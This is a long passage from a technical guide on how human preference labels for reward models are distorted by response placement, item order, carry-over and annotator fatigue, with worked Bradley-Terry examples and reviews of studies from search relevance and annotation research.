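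A harder problem is that the filter can mistake unusual preferences for inattention. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A careful user who likes model B's shorter answers may choose each model half the time, and so look like someone clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when the assumption fails. This should help when people ask about different subjects, but less when they ask the same questions and want different kinds of answer.

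### Combining live and frozen labelling

Live labelling is better when developers need to discover what people ask and how the current model fails after several turns. It also keeps the data up to date. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it hasn't seen responses like those of the latest chat model, so Meta collected new preferences before each round of training. Developers can generate fresh responses to a frozen conversation, but its earlier turns still come from an older model.

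Frozen labelling is better for measuring agreement, testing annotators, and having specialists check facts. It also works well for comparing several models, since they can all respond to the same history. That history should come from a mixture of models, because a model's earlier responses may make its next response seem more natural than another model's.

Most projects would benefit from using live labelling for most of the data and frozen labelling to check a sample. For 10,000 live conversations of four turns each, a developer could draw 200 comparisons from each turn, using at most one per conversation. Two other people would judge each comparison, seeing the full history but not the original choice. This adds 1,600 labels to the original 40,000, or 4%. If agreement is around 70%, each turn's figure has a margin of error of about six points, and a difference of about nine points between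 two turns would be statistically detectable.

Using two outside annotators makes the results easier to interpret. If they agree with each other 72% of the time but with the original annotator only 63% of the time, the person in the conversation was probably judging by a different standard. If both figures are 63%, the disagreement probably comes from comparisons that are difficult or open to differences in taste. When the gap is large, the developer should ask some of the original annotators to explain their choices before deciding whose labels to use. They may have known what they meant by an ambiguous question or been defending an answer they had already accepted.

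The software could also choose at random which response the conversation continues from in, say, a tenth of live turns, while still recording the annotator's preference. This would show how much earlier choices affect later labels, and would give the reward model some examples of conversations recovering from a poor response. Annotators should be told in advance, or they may think the software has ignored their choices. For red-teaming, the software could continue with the safer response in some conversations and the more harmful one in others, so that the data include both successful attacks and good responses to persistent attacks.

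## Which response appears first or on the left

When two responses are shown together, one appears on the left, or on top if the screen is narrow. Side bias is a tendency to choose the response in one position regardless of its content.

Readers of English usually start on the left. If the left-hand response seems good enough, an annotator may skim the other to save effort, which favours the left. An annotator who reads both in full will have read the right-hand response more recently and remember it better when choosing, which favours the right. The first response can also set expectations for the second. A list of three suggestions may look incomplete after a list of five, and a long answer may look padded after a clear two-line one.

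Annotators' position biases can cancel out in the overall results. If half of a project's annotators favor the response on the left and half favor the one on the right, each side will win about half the time, even though position decided many of the labels.

### Identical stockings

In the best-known study, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reports that 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% chose each pair, from left to right. The sample was small, so these percentages correspond to only 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. In a companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns, people also chose the rightmost one disproportionately often. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers look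 from left to right and hold off on choosing what they see early.

No participant mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the common reading that the study shows that introspection is untrustworthy. Either way, asking annotators whether position influenced them is unlikely to reveal side bias.

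Annotators' written justifications may not reveal side bias. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for reasons showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. Wu didn't measure side bias, but the experiment shows that annotators can give sensible reasons for a choice they never made.

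Later studies of shoppers have mixed results. In Japanese supermarkets, Nakajima and colleagues counted purchases of identical products stocked in two adjacent rows and found that shoppers took 54% from the right. An earlier study in Californian supermarkets had found that shoppers favoured the middle rows, and another experiment found that people favoured the right only when they were in a hurry.

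Some of the effect may come from reaching for the product. Nakajima and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm so that people would pick up items with the other hand. People using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost of four rows, while those using their left hand took 7% from that row. Annotators don't have to reach for a response, so the stockings result is a poor guide to the size of side bias in labelling.

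### A formula for side bias

Side bias adds one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = σ(Δ + βs)

Δ is the difference in score between responses A and B without any side bias. The value of s is +1 when A is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. β is the strength of the bias, and a positive β means that labelers favor the response on the left.

Suppose A comes from a new model and B from an old one, with Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.3. The last column of the table shows the score difference that a developer unaware of the bias would infer from each choice rate.

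| Placement of the new model | Share choosing it | Implied score difference |
|---|---|---|
| No side bias | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| Always on the left | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| Always on the right | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| Random | 62.0% | 0.49 |

Always putting the new model on the left adds β to its apparent advantage. If the two models were equally good, the new one would still win 57.4% of comparisons, and collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the false conclusion that it is better.

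Random placement nearly removes the error because the bias helps A as often as it hurts. The cancellation isn't exact because the logistic curve isn't a straight line. With a β of 1, random placement would give a choice rate of 59.8%, which implies a difference of 0.40 instead of 0.50. Position also still affects individual labels. Randomising turns a systematic label error into a random one, so the project needs more labels for the same precision.

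A developer who has recorded the placement can estimate Δ and β separately. The log-odds of choosing A, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 0.8 when A is on the left and 0.2 when it is on the right. Half the sum is Δ, 0.5, and half the difference is β, 0.3. This calculation assumes that β is the same for everyone. Mao, Kessels and Mee (2025), in *Beyond Randomization*, recommend a similar correction for choice experiments, in which the order of the options is balanced and the statistical model includes a term for order. This is useful when randomising is impractical, as it can be with paper questionnaires.

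Side bias has the largest effect on close comparisons. With β at 0.3, moving A from left to right lowers its chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the responses are equally good, but by only 6 percentage points if A's score is higher by 2.

### How large the bias is in people

Conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles, are closer to labelling than shopping is. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published conjoint experiments with new respondents. Each respondent saw their first pair of profiles again a few moments later, with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, people picked the same profile 77% of the time.

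Side bias could explain part of that inconsistency, so the researchers ran three more surveys to compare repeats that switched sides with repeats that didn't. Switching made little difference to self-agreement.

That result is only weak evidence that side bias is small, because self-agreement is an insensitive measure of it. In the worked example, moving response A to the other side changes its choice rate by 14 percentage points. If each choice is independent, an annotator would repeat their earlier choice 53.9% of the time in the same layout and 51.9% of the time with the sides switched. The drop in self-agreement is the square of the change in choice rate (0.14² ≈ 0.02), so a sizeable bias can produce only a small drop.

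Clayton and colleagues also used a test developed by Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), which relies only on the random assignment of attributes. They found a statistically significant effect of profile order in five of the eight studies, though the effects appeared small. However, Mao and colleagues report that ignoring profile order can severely bias estimates, and illustrate this with a packaging experiment for Procter & Gamble in Mexico.

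The direction of the bias varies. Kessels and Mee describe past experiments in which people chose either the first or the last option too often. The Danish respondents in *Not bored yet* favoured the left option at first, and annotators at Microsoft Bing also favoured the left. Position also affects choices in vertical lists. *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions* reports 15,129 choices of the best and worst item in a list. Respondents named the top item best 34% of the time and the bottom item 31%.

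There is little evidence from people on side bias in comparisons of language-model responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five annotators compare most pairs. In the combined labels, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest averaged out to no preference. Most of the gap came from the "slightly better" category, where side bias should be strongest but a small difference in quality would also appear.

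The researchers suggest that annotators may have been more impressed by the response they read last. They also acknowledge that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, and the published totals aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. If side bias caused the whole gap, β would be roughly −0.13 for the combined labels.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, ran a cleaner test by repeating 10% of the comparisons with the responses switched. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and people showed no particular lean towards either option. If every changed verdict came from someone choosing the left side both times, the left would win at most about 55% of those comparisons. Any average bias there was therefore fairly small, although it could be larger among the closest pairs.

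Estimates of position bias in people shouldn't come from studies of AI annotators. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of between 25% and 75% for language models acting as judges, far above the five-point gap in their own human data. Based on the human evidence so far, a project should expect a bias of a few points but not assume which side it will favour.

### Agreement in a shared layout

Side bias can also make annotators appear to agree when they have no preference at all. Suppose two responses are equally good and β is 1, so that each annotator picks the left-hand response 73.1% of the time. If both annotators see A on the left, the chance that they choose the same response is

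0.731² + 0.269² = 60.7%

If one sees A on the left and the other sees it on the right, the chance is

2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 39.3%

Correcting for chance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the software randomises the placement once for each pair and shows everyone the same layout. Over many pairs, A is on the left half the time, so each annotator chooses A about half the time, and expected agreement is 50%. Cohen's kappa is then (0.607 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.21, which a developer could easily mistake for weak but real agreement.

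If the software instead draws a new placement for each annotator, the two annotators will see the same layout half the time, so their average agreement is exactly 50% and kappa is zero. Randomising placement for each pair protects the comparison between models from position bias, but protecting the agreement statistic also requires randomising for each annotator.

### Placing and recording responses

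The procedure costs very little if the labelling software supports it from the start:

1. Choose the placement at random for each annotator and each comparison. When several people judge one pair, give half of them each layout if possible. In live conversations, draw a new placement at every turn.
2. Display both responses at the same moment. If one finishes loading earlier, annotators may read it first wherever it is on the screen.
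3. Store the placement with the label, the annotator's identifier and the name of the model that wrote each response.
4. Show some pairs in both layouts. Using different annotators for the two layouts avoids the risk that someone remembers an earlier answer. To measure one person's bias on particular pairs, bring the pairs back after other work, and repeat some without switching sides. Otherwise ordinary inconsistency will look like side bias.
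5. Check how often each annotator chooses the left. Someone who chooses the left in 65% of 200 randomly placed comparisons almost certainly has a bias.

Pairs with known answers need the same treatment. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion, compared models with human annotators. The correct answer was in the second position in most of the items people saw, so the annotators' tendency to choose that position could reflect either side bias or accuracy. A screening test with this fault would pass an annotator who always chose the second option.

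Detecting a small position bias takes many more comparisons than detecting a large one. Randomising the order of responses is worthwhile even in a project too small to test for this bias.

### Whether to offer a tie

When annotators must choose between two equally good responses, position may decide the label. A tie option lets them avoid choosing, and it is most useful where ties are common, such as when both responses come from the same model or the question has a short factual answer. In *PARIKSHA*, annotators still picked a winner in 53% of the cases where they had marked both responses as containing invented content. A forced choice would have made them pick one in the other 47% too.

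However, a tie is also the easiest answer for someone who doesn't want to look closely. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option so that annotators would, they hoped, examine small differences. Their data give some support to that decision. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, and a tie button might have hidden many of these. Annotators could still reject both responses as invalid, which is a different judgment from calling them equal.

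Researchers can still identify close pairs from forced choices if several people judge each pair. In Wang and colleagues' data, 22% of tasks averaged out to no preference because annotators disagreed, and the researchers excluded those tasks from training. A project that collects only one label per pair can't identify close pairs this way, so it has more reason to let annotators mark ties.

People also differ in how often they declare ties, as the translators in Läubli and colleagues' study did. If a developer discards ties, annotators who declare them often will have less influence on the reward model. A modified training loss can instead count a tie as half a vote for each response, which pushes their scores closer together.

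A reasonable compromise is to ask everyone which response they lean towards and then how much better it is, with "about equal" as the weakest answer. Because everyone answers both questions, nobody can save time by avoiding a tie. The developer can leave the "about equal" labels out of training or give them less weight, and still use the recorded leans to check for side bias.

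## How earlier items influence later judgments

Randomising the side on which each response appears removes systematic error from screen position, but earlier items also affect how annotators judge later ones. Annotators may repeat their last answer, out of habit or because the new item seems similar. They may also avoid repeating it because they expect answers to alternate. Economists have found signs of this "gambler's fallacy" in the decisions of loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires. A very good or very bad item can also shift the standard that annotators apply to the next one.

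A shift in an annotator's standard should affect comparisons less than ratings, but a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous answer can affect comparisons directly. Someone who has chosen the left-hand response five times in a row may choose the right-hand one next because they feel it is time to switch. If the sides are randomised, this doesn't favour any particular model, but it still makes the labels noisier.

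Earlier items could also affect comparisons by changing what annotators look for. For example, annotators might check facts more closely after catching a fabrication. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments below measure changes in answers and scores, not in annotators' criteria.

### Measuring carry-over

A lag regression tests whether an annotator's previous answer helps predict the current one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, used this version:

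Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Gₜ + η

Yₜ is the annotator's score for the item at position t, and Yₜ₋₁ is their score for the previous item. Gₜ is a reference score for the current item, such as an expert's label, and η is random error. β₀ is a constant, β₁ measures carry-over, and β₂ measures how closely annotators follow the reference. A positive β₁ means the previous answer pulls the current one towards it, and a negative β₁ means it pushes the current one away. For yes-or-no labels, coded as 1 and 0, β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Gₜ gives the log-odds of a yes.

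Suppose annotators decide whether responses are harmful, and experts have already labelled the same responses. The table shows how often the annotators say yes.

| | After answering no | After answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say harmless | 20% | 14% |
| Experts say harmful | 80% | 72% |

The log-odds of a yes fall from −1.39 to −1.82 for harmless responses and from 1.39 to 0.94 for harmful ones. Both drops are about 0.44, so β₁ is about −0.44. With 1,000 judgments spread evenly over the four cells, the standard error would be about 0.16. An effect of this size would be detectable, but an effect half as large could easily be missed.

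Harmful responses may come in clusters, so without the reference labels a correct run of yeses would look like carry-over. Differences between annotators can also look like carry-over, since a lenient annotator gives one high score after another. Mathur and colleagues controlled for this in their yes-or-no data by adding each annotator's share of yeses on all other items to the model.

If the order is random, a developer can avoid the problem by replacing Yₜ₋₁, the annotator's previous answer, with Gₜ₋₁, the reference score of the previous item, because an annotator's mood can affect their previous answer but not which item the software showed them.

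For comparisons, Y can be 1 when the annotator chooses the left-hand response and 0 otherwise. G is the difference in quality between the left and right responses, which a developer could estimate from other annotators' choices. β₁ measures whether people tend to choose the same side repeatedly.

A developer could test for a change of criterion with a small experiment that plants obvious fabrications at random points in the sequence. If annotators become more careful after catching one, they should reject a false claim in the next comparison more often than after an ordinary pair.

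### Text classification and translation scores

Mathur and colleagues applied their regression to four crowdsourced datasets and found carry-over in three. In the entailment task, annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another. In the event-ordering task, they decided which of two events happened first. The other two tasks were rating the emotions in news headlines and scoring how well a translation preserved a text's meaning.

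The table gives β₁ for the more reliable annotators in each dataset. The first two coefficients are changes in log-odds, so their sizes aren't comparable with those of the last two.

| Task | Answer | Items per group | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Yes or no | 20 | −0.169 |
| Event ordering | One of two | 10 | −0.567 |
| Emotion in headlines | Numerical scales | 10 | −0.01 (not significant) |
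| Translation | 100-point slider | 100 | +0.030 |

If an annotator would say yes to an ambiguous entailment item 50% of the time after a no, a coefficient of −0.169 lowers that to 46% after a yes. The event-ordering coefficient would have a large effect, lowering a 50% chance to 36%. Mathur and colleagues can't tell whether these annotators expected answers to alternate or were contrasting each item with the one before.

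The two negative results are probably less certain than their significance levels suggest. Ten annotators labelled each group of items, all in the same order. If a misleading item happened to follow a yes answer, all ten could get it wrong, and their answers would look like ten independent pieces of evidence for carry-over. The event-ordering result also depends on removing annotators who gave the same answer to everything. The paper's table shows a positive coefficient before their removal, although its text describes a negative one.

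For headlines, annotators gave six other ratings before rating the same emotion again, which may have weakened any carry-over. The dataset was also small, so it remains unclear whether putting other questions between two similar judgments would reduce carry-over in preference labelling.

The translation effect was positive but tiny. When an annotator scored one translation a full standard deviation higher, their score for the next rose by only 0.03 standard deviations. Among annotators who had failed the quality checks, it rose by 0.192. Among reliable annotators, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of their 100 items to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that annotators were still learning to use the scale at the start. If so, a few practice items should help with ratings of single responses, but they may help less with comparisons, which have no scale to learn.

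### Contrast and assimilation in relevance judging

Studies of search-engine relevance judging have measured carry-over with longer texts. Annotators often work through a long list of documents for the same query, which is more like rating many responses to one prompt than choosing between two.

Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, controlled the quality of the first 20 documents that annotators saw and then compared their labels for the next 28. The experiment used three search topics and a four-point scale. Annotators who started with highly relevant documents gave lower labels afterwards than those who started with poor ones, a contrast effect that lasted beyond the next item. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, put the net difference at about 0.3 points.

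Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, mostly found the opposite. They selected 400 Bing search queries and chose a target document for each. One group of annotators judged only the targets. Two other groups each judged a different document for the same query immediately before the target. The study used 220 annotators in total, and three people from each group rated each document "Bad", "Good" or "Perfect".

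When the target followed a document rated Good or Perfect, annotators were more likely to give it the same label as that document than people who had seen the target alone. When it followed a document rated Bad, they were less likely to label it Bad. Differences in strictness could explain some of the first result, because a generous annotator would rate both documents highly. They can't explain the result for Bad documents, since strict annotators should have labelled more of the targets Bad as well.

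Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, had earlier found that annotators tended to repeat labels in data from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. According to Thomas and colleagues, labelling one document relevant raised the chance of the same label for the next by a relative 22%, for example from 25% to about 30%. Shokouhi and colleagues point out that the 2010 study had no labels from people who had seen the documents separately. Some of the repetition could therefore have come from similar documents appearing next to each other.

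Carry-over may also affect feedback that developers infer from behaviour. In six weeks of Bing search logs, Shokouhi and colleagues found that when people opened two results for one query, those who left the first page within 15 seconds were more likely to leave the second one quickly. A badly worded query could explain this by returning two poor results, so the researchers also compared visits to the same pages with and without an earlier click. The time people spent on the pages still differed. A chatbot company that treats a quick exit as a sign of a bad answer could face a similar problem if the previous answer had already annoyed the user.

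Seeing the same source repeatedly may gradually raise the scores annotators give it. Thomas and colleagues found that Bing's annotators scored a web page about half a point higher, out of 100, for each earlier page they had seen from the same site, or about two points higher by the fifth page. Familiarity could explain this, but sites that appear often in search results may also be better. In preference labelling, annotators could similarly come to favour one model's style as they get used to it, even if the model's name is hidden.

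### Why the direction changes

Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that a single document is unlikely to change what an annotator expects from the whole list, but 20 excellent documents can. The last item could then pull a judgment towards it at the same time as the longer history pushes the judgment away. A lag regression could test this by adding the average quality of the preceding 20 items as a separate term.

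The similarity between neighbouring items may matter too, as survey theories of assimilation and contrast predict. Thomas and colleagues draw on the idea that people start from their previous judgment and adjust it for the differences they notice. If the next document seems similar, they adjust too little, and its label stays close to the previous one. Good and Perfect documents are both relevant, so they resemble each other more than either resembles a Bad one. This could explain why assimilation appeared after Good and Perfect documents but not after Bad ones.

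The answer options can also produce order effects. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) describes a 1988 experiment in which people rated 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale. They avoided very high and very low scores at the start, apparently saving them for later items. As a result, the best documents received lower scores than they deserved when they came first. A similar study in 2004 varied the number of documents from 5 to 75 and found no order effects with either 5 or 75. The researchers thought people given 75 documents had become too tired to consider their answers carefully.

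Annotators' expectations about the mix of items are another possible cause. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), in *Relatively Relevant*, note that TREC's annotators often helped write the search topics, which organisers selected partly for having a suitable number of relevant documents. After a run of relevant documents, annotators might therefore become stricter to keep the total reasonable. An annotator who expects about half the responses in a project to be good could do the same.

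Sanderson and colleagues also found that annotators labelled similar items more consistently when the items appeared close together. They searched TREC's records for pairs of nearly identical documents that the same person had judged. In one web collection, pairs with matching labels were on average 207 places apart, compared with 455 for pairs with different labels. Matching pairs also had more similar documents between them, which may have reminded annotators of the standard they had been using. However, annotators may have recognised a near copy and repeated their earlier label, so their consistency doesn't show that the labels were right.

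These studies don't allow a confident prediction about preference labelling. Assimilation seems more likely when annotators rate similar responses to one prompt, and contrast when they have just seen many unusually good or bad responses. An ordering scheme shouldn't depend on knowing in advance which effect will occur.

### Ranked order and random order

Search evaluations provide the largest tests of how order affects agreement. Organisers collect the top results from many search systems and ask annotators to judge them. Some organisers show the documents in random order, while others start with those that many systems ranked highly. Supporters of ranked order argue that annotators learn what a relevant document looks like from the clear examples at the top. Critics worry that annotators will overrate whatever comes first.

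Small studies gave conflicting results about how document order affects agreement between assessors. *The Effect of Document Order and Topic Difficulty on Assessor Agreement* (2016), a pilot study by Damessie and colleagues, found higher agreement when documents appeared in order of identification number than when they appeared in decreasing order of relevance. In 2018, Damessie and colleagues found higher agreement with decreasing order of relevance than with true random order, using 30 documents for each of eight topics. Order by identification number isn't random, because it can place documents from the same source together and so create clusters of relevant ones.

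Sakai and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 24 computer science students and 160 search topics. Eight students judged each of 32,375 documents, four in ranked order and four in random order, producing 259,000 labels. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because the original contained a serious error.) Agreement between students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.433 for random order and 0.423 for ranked order. Averaged over topics, it was 0.293 and 0.279, a difference that was not statistically significant. They estimate that reliably detecting such a small difference would take over 1,000 topics. Students spent about the same time on each document in both orders.

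The order still affected the labels. Students using the ranked lists tended to favour the documents that many search systems had placed near the top. When the researchers used the labels to rank the search systems, sets of labels collected in the same order produced broadly similar rankings, but sets collected in different orders could produce rankings that differed more. Two groups can therefore have almost the same level of internal agreement while applying somewhat different standards.

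In the team's next study, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023), seven researchers judged results for 50 search topics they had written themselves, using ranked order for half the topics and random order for the rest. Two groups of hired annotators judged everything in ranked order. Average agreement between the researchers and the hired annotators, measured by kappa, did not differ significantly between the topics the researchers judged in ranked order and those they judged in random order.

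A count of individual documents showed a larger gap. Among documents the topic writer found relevant, at least one of the two hired annotators disagreed on 24% (383 of 1,592) when the topic writer had used ranked order and 39% (613 of 1,587) when the topic writer had used random order. For documents the topic writer found irrelevant, the order made almost no difference to how often both hired annotators disagreed.

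This gap doesn't show that ranked order produces better labels. The hired annotators always used ranked order, so the lower figure comes from people who had all seen the same sequence. The earlier documents could have influenced their later judgments in the same way, making their answers more similar. Each condition also covered only 25 topics, and some topics may have been easier than others. The significance test treated more than 3,000 documents as independent, which overstates the certainty.

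### Why one order for everyone hides carry-over

Crowdsourcing projects often shuffle the items once and then show every annotator the same order. Shuffling prevents a developer from putting one model's responses in favourable positions, but every annotator still sees each item after the same one. If an excellent response makes the next one look poor, it does so for all of them, and averaging more labels won't remove the error.

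Mathur and colleagues found this pattern in their translation data. When they used one annotator's score per sentence, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was still 0.12 when they averaged 15 annotators' scores, which should have removed most individual errors.

The size of the bias is uncertain. A coefficient of 0.03 for carry-over implies a gap of only about 0.07, so some of the larger gap may have arisen because better translations happened to follow other good ones. But the regression may also underestimate carry-over. Its reference score was the average across annotators who had all seen the same order, so it already contained any bias they shared, and the regression would treat part of that bias as a real difference in quality. The data can't separate these explanations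 because they include only one order.

Giving each annotator a different order removes most of the carry-over error from the average rating. Suppose carry-over typically moves a rating by half a point. If ten annotators see the same sequence, their average can be off by the full half point. Shuffling the sequence independently for each annotator makes the errors partly cancel, so the average is typically off by about 0.5/√10, or 0.16 points. Agreement may fall, but only because the annotators no longer share the same error.

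The random condition in the large study by Sakai and colleagues probably didn't have this benefit, because they prepared only one ranked list and one random list for each topic, so annotators in the random condition also shared an order. The study therefore compared two shared orders and doesn't show how much agreement would change if each annotator had a different one.

How much carry-over matters depends on how the labels are used. Mathur and colleagues expect it to have little effect on the overall ranking of translation systems, because each system's output appears after a random mix of good and bad items. Individual scores are still biased, however. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so errors in those labels can affect it even if they average out across the systems being compared.

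### Three ways to order comparisons

Giving each annotator a separate random order is the best default. It turns much of the carry-over from earlier items into random label error and lets developers measure what remains. Where comparisons share a long document, the software can keep them together but shuffle both the groups and the comparisons within each group, again separately for each annotator. Shuffling takes almost no extra effort, although annotators switch between unrelated tasks more often if the groups are small.

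Another option is to order items from easy to hard. Ji-Ung Lee, Jan-Christoph Klie and Iryna Gurevych proposed such "annotation curricula" in 2022 so that annotators could learn a task while doing it. In preference labelling, an easy comparison might be between a correct answer and an obviously wrong one, and a hard comparison between two good answers with different strengths. Starting with easy comparisons could help annotators understand a complicated guideline before they apply it to close cases.

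When comparisons run from easy to hard, the effects of difficulty can be mistaken for fatigue. A long run of obvious choices could also teach people to look for one decisive mistake, a poor habit when both responses are sound. A reasonable compromise is to start with 10 or 20 easy comparisons as training, leave those labels out of the dataset, and then present the rest in random order.

In active learning, a reward model's scores determine which pairs annotators label next. The developer trains the model on the labels collected so far, scores the remaining pairs, and selects those whose two items have nearly equal scores, where the model is least certain. These labels are meant to be more informative than labels for random pairs, but annotators may then see mostly close comparisons, where a small influence from the previous pair can decide the answer.

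Early mistakes can also affect which comparisons come later. Suppose carry-over leads an annotator to reject several concise answers. The reward model then scores concise answers lower. This changes which pairs look uncertain, so the next selection depends partly on the annotator's error. Because the order of comparisons is no longer independent of earlier judgments, an ordinary lag regression is harder to interpret.

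Search evaluations have used related methods that choose the next documents to label based on the labels collected so far. In 2017, one TREC project started annotators on a fixed set of documents so that they could learn the topic and revise their first labels before the adaptive stage began. According to Sakai and colleagues, its organisers recognised that showing highly ranked documents first might bias annotators, but did not test for this bias. Adaptive selection also makes revising a label awkward, because the system has already used that label to choose later documents.

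Developers can keep much of the benefit of active learning without choosing comparisons one at a time. They could have the model select 500 informative pairs, add 100 random ones, and shuffle all 600 separately for each annotator. The reward model would then update only after annotators finished the whole set. The random pairs would let developers check whether the selected ones had distorted the picture of people's preferences, and the separate shuffles would keep the order within each round independent of the answers.

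## Session length, fatigue and changes over time

Labels can change over an afternoon or over a project lasting months, even when every annotator gets a separate random order. Annotators may be getting tired or better at the task, or their standards may be drifting. Sometimes the items have become harder. A break should help a tired annotator, but it won't help if the project has moved on to harder prompts.

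### Telling the causes apart

The table shows what each cause should do on its own. Real data usually contain a mixture.

| Cause | Speed | Agreement with other annotators | Label rates | After a night's rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Often faster, as annotators skip checks | Falls | Move towards the easiest answer and vary less | Labels mostly recover |
| Learning | Faster, especially at the start | Rises or holds steady | Settle down | The improvement mostly remains |
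| Drift | Little change | Falls if annotators move apart, holds if they move together | Shift gradually | The shift remains |
| Harder items | Slower | Falls | Depend on the items | No change until the items change |

Labeling speed alone can't distinguish fatigue from learning. The effect of rest is more useful for identifying fatigue, which should ease overnight, while drift should not. Giving each annotator a separate random order rules out harder items as an explanation for changes within a session. It doesn't rule them out over months if the developer replaces the chat model with a stronger one whose responses are harder to tell apart.

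Label rates reveal little in comparisons with randomised sides, where left and right should each win about half the time anyway. A better sign is how far annotators rely on something easy to see, such as length. This can be added to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen at time t) = σ(αₜΔ + γₜL)

Suppose an annotator at time t chooses response A over response B with probability σ(αₜΔ + γₜL), where σ is the logistic function. Δ is how much better A is than B, estimated from other people's labels, and L is how much longer A is, in hundreds of words. αₜ and γₜ are the weights the annotator gives to quality and length at time t. If A is better by one point but 200 words shorter, an annotator with α at 1 and γ at 0.1 chooses A 69% of the time. If α falls to 0.6 and γ rises to 0.3 by the third hour, the annotator chooses A 50% of the time. If both weights return to their earlier values the next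 morning, the cause was probably fatigue. If γ stays high, the annotator's standard has probably drifted towards longer answers.

### Fifty tweets in a row

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the tweet labels that Kern and colleagues had collected under five screen designs. Each of the 908 annotators had judged whether 50 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The later a tweet came, the less likely it was to get either label. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

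The decline appeared in all five designs for both labels, but it was statistically significant in only five of the ten cases. Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may be the main cause. They had no reference labels to show whether the later answers were worse, and people may instead have grown used to coarse language.

A larger weakness is that all 15 people who labelled a group of tweets saw them in the same order. If milder tweets happened to come late, the labels would show a decline even if nobody's judgment changed. Each of the 60 groups had its own order, so these accidents should partly cancel out. But the published standard errors are about what we would expect from 44,550 independent labels, and 15 labels of the same tweet aren't independent. If those labels have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 5.2, and the standard errors should be more than twice as large.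 The decline for offensive language would still be significant, but the decline for hate speech would not.

The two designs in which annotators answered one question about all 50 tweets before starting on the other avoid this problem. The tweets and their order were the same, so only the timing of each question differed. The share of tweets labelled offensive was 4.6 percentage points lower when that question came second, and the share labelled hateful was 1.7 points lower. Both differences are consistent with a decline over time, but annotators in the second round had also seen the tweets before and had just spent 50 screens labelling them for the other category.

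A similar decline is more likely in yes-or-no questions about harm that accompany a comparison than in the comparison itself, which has no "no" answer for annotators to default to. A project that asks such questions over several hundred items should check whether the rate of yes answers falls within each session.

### Scores at Microsoft Bing

Thomas and colleagues had far more data, from routine evaluation of Bing's search results. Annotators rated web pages on five levels from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. The main analyses used several hundred thousand scores from about 20 combinations of language and region. Microsoft trained and tested these annotators, audited their work, and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Less closely supervised workers would probably show larger effects.

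Scores were lowest between 2 and 6 in the morning, local time, and highest in the late morning and early afternoon. The hourly averages ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 above it. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between annotators, so it wasn't just that stricter people worked at night. The researchers suggest mood and fatigue as possible causes.

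The day of the week mattered less, with average scores ranging from 1.0 point below the mean to 1.2 points above it. Scores were generally higher early in the week, but this varied by country. Annotators in the United States gave much higher scores at weekends, while those in Spain gave very low ones on Mondays.

These are large effects for Bing, where two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. If annotators scored the old version at 4 a.m. and the new one at noon, the new version could appear better for that reason alone. In April 2021, one of Bing's measures fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight, though it normally varied by about 0.1 points a day. It recovered when the team collected new labels. The drop coincided with a major religious festival in the countries where scores changed most, but the team could never confirm that the festival caused it.

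Scores also rose within a session, which the researchers defined as a run of labels with no break longer than an hour. They rose by 1.09 points per hour, or 0.013 points per label, which implies about 84 labels an hour, or 43 seconds each. Annotators spent 0.16 seconds less on each successive label, so after an hour at that pace they would be about 13 seconds faster per label. Their scores also became less varied.

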